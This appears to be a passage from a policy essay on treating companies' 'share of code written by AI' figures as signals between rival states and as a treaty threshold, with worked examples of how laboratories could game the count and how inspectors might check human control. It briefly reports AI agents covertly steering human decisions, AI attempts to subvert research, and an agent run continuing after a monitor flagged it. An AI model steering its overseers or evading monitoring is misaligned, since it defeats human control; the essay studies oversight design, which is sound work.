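| State that fears attack or restraint | "AI writes little of our code" | 70% | 98% | 15% |
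| State that fears attack or restraint | "AI writes almost all our code" | 30% | 2% | 79% |

A convenient statement barely changes the listener's mind, but one against the speaker's interest changes it a lot, because the speaker would rarely make it if it were false.

The listener also has to know the speaker's interest. If a state that seems frightened is trying to scare its rival out of the race, the last row does not apply, and the listener's belief should be 23% instead of 79%. Governments often misjudge each other's motives, and the error here would be largest in the case that seemed most informative.

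For the same reason, the least flattering parts of a company's account can be more useful to a rival than the headline. Anthropic's June document reported that Mythos Preview often improved on its researchers' mistaken choices. A footnote adds that when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had already been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A company that wanted only to impress would have left this out. The result also bears more directly on research judgement than the share of merged lines does.

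A public statement reaches several audiences. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that addressing two audiences together can make a speaker more honest than addressing either alone. A company that exaggerated its automation to investors might alarm regulators or a foreign government, and one that played it down for regulators might disappoint investors. But this pressure to be honest is weak if the company can choose a definition that satisfies both. Investors can read "AI generates 75% of our new code and engineers approve it" as a sign of growth, while regulators or a foreign government can read it as a sign of human control.

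### Making a false claim expensive

A costly signal is a statement or act that is more burdensome for a sender if what it conveys is false. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a state to send one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public pledge that its leaders would suffer politically for breaking. Fearon was writing about threats to use force, but both ideas can apply to claims about AI research.

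Heavy spending on data centres shows that a company or state is serious about AI, but it is weak evidence of automation, because a laboratory whose researchers made every decision themselves would want the computers too. A signal that ties the sender's hands, by exposing it to consequences if its claim is false, is more promising. Anthropic's securities filing does this to some extent, since the company is more accountable for a claim there than for one in an interview. An invitation to outside inspectors would do it more thoroughly.

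Suppose a company gains 10 units if others believe it is highly automated. It loses 2 units by giving inspectors access, because it gives up some secrecy. If its claim is false, the inspectors have a 60% chance of finding out, in which case the company gains nothing and loses another 20 units as a penalty.

| How the company makes its claim | Gain if the claim is true | Gain if the claim is false |
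| --- | --- | --- |
| Press release | 10 | 10 |
| Press release followed by inspection | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 − 2 − 0.6 × 20 = −10 |

With inspection, only a company whose claim is true has reason to make it. But the penalty also has to cover misleading choices about which code to count. If inspectors check only whether AI wrote 92% of some body of code, a company that chose that code to make itself look good still gains 8.

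It is harder for a state to prove that its automation is *low*. It could open a repository of human-written code, but this wouldn't rule out a second laboratory elsewhere. The verification measures that Hendrycks and Khoja favour, such as checking the location of AI chips and inspecting data centres with the help of AI, would make a laboratory like that harder to hide. They could also show a potential saboteur what to attack, so states with the most to fear from sabotage may be especially reluctant to accept them.

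### What Chinese companies have announced

Chinese technology companies have made the same kinds of claim as American ones, mostly at conferences. According to press reports, Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the company's coding assistant, Comate, generated 27% of the code Baidu added each day. Tencent was reported in September 2025 as saying that AI generated about half of its new code. ByteDance's best-known figure, from the summer of 2025, was that more than 80% of its engineers used its coding tool, Trae. None of the companies explained in these announcements how it had counted, and all the figures predate the field's move to agents.

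At face value, Baidu passed a quarter of code written by AI six months before Google did, and Tencent reached half at about the same time as Google. These figures don't show that China was level with the United States or slightly ahead in AI research. Like Google's, they cover businesses such as search, games and advertising, and nobody outside the companies knows how they treated pasted text, which made a large difference at Google.

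ByteDance's 80% is the share of engineers who use an AI tool, not the share of code written by AI. If 80% of engineers use a tool, AI writes 30% of their code, and all engineers produce the same amount of code, AI writes 24% of the total. A hurried reader might still compare ByteDance's 80% with Anthropic's.

Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance also have familiar motives for publishing a code share, because they all offer their coding tools to other developers. A Chinese laboratory with no such product has much less reason to publish one, so American officials would learn very little from its silence. They can't use the GitHub study's estimate for China instead, because it doesn't cover private code.

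The two governments could make the figures comparable by asking companies to count lines merged in a given month, exclude auto-generated code, and state how they count edited drafts. Until then, American and Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that large companies in the other country have adopted AI coding widely, but they can't use the figures to rank the two countries.

### What a rival can still learn

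A series of claims is harder to fake than a single one. A company that exaggerated in 2024 would have to keep its later figures consistent with the first, even as employees left for competitors and outside researchers published their own estimates. The share of code that Anthropic reports as AI-written has risen too much since early 2025 for changes in definition to explain, so a rival government can infer roughly when the company's engineers began using agents to write most of their code. If that government knew when its own laboratories had done the same, it could estimate how many months apart they were in adopting agents for coding, though not in research as a whole.

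Agreement with other evidence also helps if that evidence is independent. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is partly independent, because METR drew its own conclusions from internal data and did not rely on code share. The paper by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion isn't independent. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, and it presents Anthropic's 80% near the start of its evidence that AI is automating research. But the figure comes from Anthropic's June document, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote both. A foreign analyst who found the number in both places might think two sources had confirmed it.

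A code share is most useful to a rival government as a reason to ask further questions. Officials in the new dialogue could ask which code a figure covers, who decides to start a large training run, and whether any AI system may launch experiments without approval. The answers would also be unverified at first, but specific answers are easier to compare with intelligence reports than a percentage is, and an evasive answer can be revealing. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators. Code share would be an easy first item to exchange because the companies have already published it.

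### Marketing mistaken for strategy

The chief danger is that officials in one country will treat another country's advertising as a statement of strategic intent. A figure's meaning can also change considerably before it reaches them. In its headline about Anthropic's merged code, The Next Web reported that Claude was writing 80% of "its own code", which sounds like a model rewriting itself. The article explained that the figure referred to the company's codebase and that Anthropic did not claim to have reached self-improvement.

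Even careful writers can strengthen a claim when they summarise it. Anthropic put 26% of its work at the level where AI does most of a task and people supervise. Chan and colleagues describe that work as "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". The description is defensible, but a government watching for "fully autonomous" research might notice "autonomously" and overlook the mention of human supervision.

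If a government acted on such a reading, its rival might also misunderstand the response. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when verbal warnings fail, an early act of sabotage can communicate that a line has been crossed. If a remark on an earnings call prompted the sabotage, the rival would have little chance of guessing which line it had crossed. It might conclude that the attacker objected to its whole AI industry, and prepare for worse attacks.

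A rival government could also make the mistake of dismissing every code-share claim as marketing. Companies have announced high code shares so often that it could mistake a true report of a dangerous change for another advertisement. Amodei's claim that his prediction had come true, which Redwood Research disputed, gave foreign analysts a reason to discount his later statements.

Officials in the company's own country can't easily correct a misreading. No American agency has confirmed Anthropic's 90% figure, so if Chinese officials asked an American diplomat about it, the diplomat could neither vouch for it nor convincingly dismiss it. If the US government learned that rivals were acting on such figures, it might press companies to report lower ones or stop publishing them. Either change would make the published figures less informative just as foreign governments began to depend on them.

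Both governments could reduce the danger by telling each other that they don't regard company code shares as evidence of fully automated research. These assurances would also be easy to give whether or not they were true. But such statements are most believable when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, and neither government gains from an attack based on a misunderstanding.

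## A code-share threshold in an agreement between states: a worked example

Suppose two states agree to consult each other, and if necessary to halt large training runs, once AI writes 90% of a laboratory's merged code. The laboratories in the calculations below are imaginary. The drafters would have to define every term in the threshold, because a laboratory close to 90% would otherwise choose the definitions that suit it.

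### Drafting the clause

The operative text might read:

> Each state shall notify the other within 14 days of the end of any quarter in which AI wrote at least 90% of the code that a covered laboratory merged. The states shall consult within 30 days of the notice. If they cannot agree that people direct the laboratory's research, the laboratory shall not start any training run above the agreed size until the states agree that people do.

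The definitions would take up more space than the clause.

| Question | Draft answer |
| --- | --- |
| Which organisations? | Any that owns or rents more than 10,000 AI chips, with its subsidiaries and contractors |
| Which repositories? | All that hold code for training, testing or running AI models |
| What unit? | Lines added or changed, after a standard program has formatted them; moved lines don't count |
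| What period? | The total for a calendar quarter |
| What counts as AI-written? | Any line that a model composed, unless a person then changed more than half of it |
| What about auto-generated code? | It counts neither as AI's nor as people's, and stays out of the total |
| Who counts? | Inspectors whom both states appoint |

A programmer can lay out the same program in 6,000 long lines or 12,000 short ones, so a laboratory with 94,000 AI-written lines and 6,000 human-written lines could lower its AI share from 94% to 88.7% by splitting each human-written line in two. Formatting all the code the same way before counting prevents this.

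The measurement period matters because a laboratory controls when it merges code. If the clause required two consecutive months above 90%, a laboratory could merge 150,000 AI lines in one month and 38,000 in the next, with 6,000 human lines in each. Its monthly shares would be 96% and 86%, and it could alternate like this for years without triggering the clause. Its share for the two months combined would be 94%, so the draft uses the total for a whole quarter.

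The last entry is the hardest. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves on safety. METR examined Anthropic's data at the company's invitation, in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date, but a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Inspectors under an agreement would need access that a laboratory couldn't withdraw. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, an arms-control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that states can verify limits on complex technologies, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build.

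### Getting below 90%

A laboratory merges 94,000 lines of code written by AI and 6,000 written by people in a quarter. The AI share is 94%, so the clause applies. The laboratory's managers could bring the share below the threshold in several ways without changing the research.

| What changes | AI lines counted | All lines counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94,000 | 100,000 | 94% |
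| 5,000 auto-generated lines enter the count | 94,000 | 105,000 | 89.5% |
| 50,000 AI lines go to a repository outside the count | 44,000 | 50,000 | 88% |
| The laboratory credits 5,000 AI lines to staff | 89,000 | 100,000 | 89% |

These changes work because the threshold is so high. At a share of 90%, there are nine AI lines for every non-AI line, so each additional non-AI line offsets nine AI lines. The laboratory has 6,000 non-AI lines, so it reaches the threshold at 54,000 AI lines, and it has 94,000. To get below 90%, it has to move just over 40,000 AI lines out of the count, add 4,445 non-AI lines, or relabel just over 4,000 AI lines as non-AI. Raising the threshold makes the problem worse, because each additional non-AI line offsets 19 AI lines at 95% and 99 at 99%.

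Excluding auto-generated code stops the first of these tricks, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to pass off AI-written code as the output of a template. Inspectors could catch this by running the conventional tools themselves and checking whether they produce the same files. They would need the tools and templates as well as the finished code.

The clause has to cover every repository that the laboratory's AI research uses, including those of contractors, or the laboratory could move code to repositories it doesn't cover. The laboratory's own list isn't enough, since the repository that matters may be missing from it. Inspectors could pick training jobs at random from the data centre's records and trace each program back to its repository. Those records also show what the laboratory is working on and how much computing power each project gets. Chan and colleagues, in their paper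 on measuring automation, rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors.

Relabelling is harder to stop. The draft definition credits a line to whoever composed it, but an employee can read an agent's code on one screen and type it on another. A typist working at 40 words a minute could copy 5,000 lines of eight words each in about 17 hours, or two days' work. Inspectors could compare the merged code with the agents' logs, but they would need to see those logs in full, including sessions on machines outside the main system, and to interview staff.

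A laboratory could also report a share below the threshold by honest mistake. If its attribution procedure wrongly credits one AI line in twenty to staff, it misses 4,700 of the 94,000 AI lines and reports 89.3%. Inspectors could measure this error by submitting code of known authorship and checking how much of it the procedure attributes correctly. This adapts a proposal by Pistillo and colleagues that companies plant flaws in agents' work and see how many get past reviewers. Inspectors would need permission to put test code through the laboratory's normal process, and the test would not expose the typist.

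### Getting up to 90%

A laboratory may also want a higher share, to impress customers or to persuade a rival that it is ahead. Suppose it merges 6,000 lines written by AI and 6,000 written by people, so AI's share is 50%. It then has AI write 48,000 lines of tests, programs that check whether other programs work. AI has now written 54,000 of 60,000 lines, or 90%.

The extra lines take very little compute to generate. Pistillo and colleagues report that in September OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematics problem, and that they generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At roughly ten tokens a line, 48,000 lines of tests would take 480,000 tokens, less than four millionths of that total. The amount of code is also growing outside the laboratories. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in all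 of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026.

Leaving all tests out of the count would help a laboratory trying to get below the threshold. If 50,000 of the first laboratory's 94,000 AI lines were tests, leaving them out would reduce its share from 94% to 88%. A better rule would count tests separately and exclude only those that check nothing new. Inspectors can find these by breaking the program in many places and noting which tests never fail. They would need a working copy of the codebase and computers to run it on, which is far more access than counting lines requires.

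Under all these rules, the percentage would be reasonably accurate. But inspectors with this much access could directly examine how the laboratory conducts its research, and would have little need to infer it from the code.

### False alarms and misses

If the クlause is meant to stop full automation, even an accurate count could trigger it too early, as it would at Anthropic now. The company reports that Claude writes over 90% of its merged code but carries out no measured part of its AI R&D fully autonomously.

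How much that matters depends on what the threshold triggers. An early consultation takes little effort and could be useful, since Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to remove people from the process entirely between 2027 and 2028. An early halt would be very disruptive and might bind only one side. If the other state's laboratories were at 70%, they could continue while Anthropic stopped. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up.

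The false alarm would also be permanent. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code entirely and review AI's code instead. It thinks the most likely future is one where AI development is substantially automated but people still set research directions and judge results. In that future every leading laboratory would be above 90% every quarter, so the notices would keep arriving, and the other state could not tell from them whether people had stopped directing the research.

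The opposite error, a miss, occurs when AI takes over the research while the code share stays low. A laboratory ordinarily has no reason to let AI choose the experiments while people write the code, but a state that wanted to evade the clause could afford to hire the programmers. If conventional tools generated much of the code, excluding their output would raise the measured AI share, but that share would describe only the small amount of code that remained.

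The threshold can also miss automated research when nobody is evading it. Much experimental code is run once and never merged, so agents could run thousands of experiments without merging a line. Averages can also hide an automated project. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI may already lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most of the company's work. Suppose a laboratory has twenty projects that each merge 5,000 lines. AI runs one of them without human direction and writes all its code, while people direct the other nineteen and AI writes 80% of the code. The laboratory's share is (5,000 + 76,000) ÷ 100,000, or 81%, so the clause doesn't apply.

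Lowering the threshold to 80% would catch this laboratory, but it would also catch many where people direct everything, and no other percentage would separate the two kinds of laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a related problem that also affects better measures. AI research might be almost entirely automated but still depend on people for one activity, such as setting its general direction. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures.

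The notice could also come late. A laboratory that crossed the line at the start of a quarter might not have to report it for 104 days, including the 14 days allowed for the notice. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the laboratory would by then have made as much progress as it previously made in nearly seven months.

Companies' own thresholds for automated research are closer to the real concern but harder to measure. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, as Chan and colleagues quote it, applies to a model whose effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Two governments could argue for months about whether a model had that effect, but they could at least agree on how to count lines of code. The drafters would therefore be tempted to choose code share, even though it measures the wrong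 thing.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The two standard warnings about such targets date from the 1970s. One came from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who was writing about attempts to control Britain's money supply. Officials had relied on a statistical relationship between interest rates and demand for money that broke down in the early 1970s. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), he remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

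The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about government programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more officials use a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime, when police lowered the crime figures by leaving some offences unrecorded and classifying others as less serious.

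Laboratories whose AI writes more of the code also tend to let it do more of the research. Both rose together at Anthropic in 2026 because staff gave Claude whatever work it could do well, and nobody outside the company penalized either figure. Under the clause, a laboratory could change its code share to avoid a halt, which would weaken this regularity. Moving AI-written lines to an exempt repository is much like moving a crime to a lesser category. Campbell's point about distortion also applies, because a laboratory that has staff retype AI's code or floods its codebase with useless tests ends up with worse records or worse software.

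Goodhart's and Campbell's laws apply to any measure that governments might use, including Anthropic's automation index and counts of researchers, but they don't rule all of them out. Goodhart said that regularities *tend* to collapse under pressure, and Campbell said that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more it gets corrupted. Campbell also thought that school tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost this value when scores became the goal. So the laws are a strong argument against letting a 90% share alone decide whether a laboratory must halt, and a weaker one against collecting the figure if less depends on it.

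### Code share as a reason to inspect

The agreement could make less depend on the code share by having 90% trigger questions or an inspection instead of a halt. But a laboratory that expects an inspection to lead to a halt still has a reason to avoid the inspection. Suppose a laboratory loses 100 units from a halt and 2 from an inspection. The inspectors have a 10% chance of wrongly recommending a halt if people direct the research, and a 90% chance of recommending one if AI directs nearly all of it.

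| Who directs the research | Expected cost of reaching 90% if a halt follows | Expected cost if an inspection follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 |
| Mostly AI | 100 | 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 |

The milder rule removes most of the motive to cheat for the laboratory with little to hide, but hardly reduces it for the other laboratory. A low share therefore can't exempt a laboratory from inspection. If inspectors also visited a random quarter of the laboratories below 90% every three months, a laboratory that faked a low share would have a 68% chance of a visit within a year (1 − 0.75⁴). Code share would then affect only the order of the visits, and a laboratory would gain much less by faking it.

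The inspectors should also ask for the counts behind the percentage: AI lines, human lines, auto-generated lines and lines of unknown authorship, for each repository. In the first example, moving code would cut the quarter's AI lines from 94,000 to 44,000, although the agents used as much computing power as before. Adding template files would show up as 5,000 new auto-generated lines. A laboratory could fake these figures too, but it would have to keep them consistent with its computing records, staff numbers and earlier reports.

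Once the inspection begins, inspectors should ask who directs the research. Pistillo and colleagues suggest asking how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion, whether AI leads every task in any line of research, and which decisions the company reserves for people. A list of reserved decisions doesn't prove that people make them. In one trial they cite, AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, and measuring how many the human decision-makers reject.

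The inspectors could also ask how quickly people can intervene. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A foreign government would learn more about human control from the response time than from the share of code the agent wrote.

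Code share shouldn't decide when a halt ends, either. A laboratory at 94% could get below the threshold by merging a few thousand lines of human-written code while AI still directed the same research. The draft clause avoids this by ending a halt only when the states agree that people direct the work. They would still need someone to settle disputes, since either state could keep the other's laboratory closed by refusing to agree.

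### Who should receive which data

Companies would not willingly give a foreign state most of the information that inspectors need. Chan and colleagues, for example, rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it exposes a company's strategy. Pistillo and colleagues want a new American standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to have a task force write a reporting standard. Companies would disclose the data confidentially to the authorities, publish it in safety reports, or both, and independent assessors would examine it. California's Government Operations Agency has already recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

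Both papers are mainly about what a company should tell its own government or the public. An agreement between rivals needs another channel, and the data could be divided like this:

| Recipient | Data |
| --- | --- |
| The other state | Line counts by category for each laboratory; the inspectors' finding on who directs the research |
| Joint inspectors | Repositories, agents' logs, records of training jobs, interviews with staff |
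| The laboratory's own government | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the use of computing power, automation levels for each kind of task |
| Outside researchers | Estimates of researcher numbers and computing use from public sources |

The third and fourth rows follow proposals in the two papers, and this clause would add the first two. Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals, which would protect secrets but wouldn't work for a threshold that applies to each laboratory. If three laboratories of equal size had shares of 97%, 80% and 75%, the industry-wide share would be 84%, and the other state wouldn't learn that one of them had passed 90%.

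A government that wants its companies to stay ahead may not check carefully whether they understate their automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent third parties corroborate companies' results, or that outside organisations collect the data by a standard method. Under an agreement between rivals, the other state would also have to trust those organisations, so the two states would appoint them jointly.

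The joint inspectors could tell both states their conclusions without sharing the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic is a partial precedent, because METR kept the right to disclose whether a finding depended significantly on something the company had removed. A rival government would probably want more before it accepted that a laboratory with a 94% code share was harmless. It might ask to choose some of the inspectors, or the training jobs they traced.
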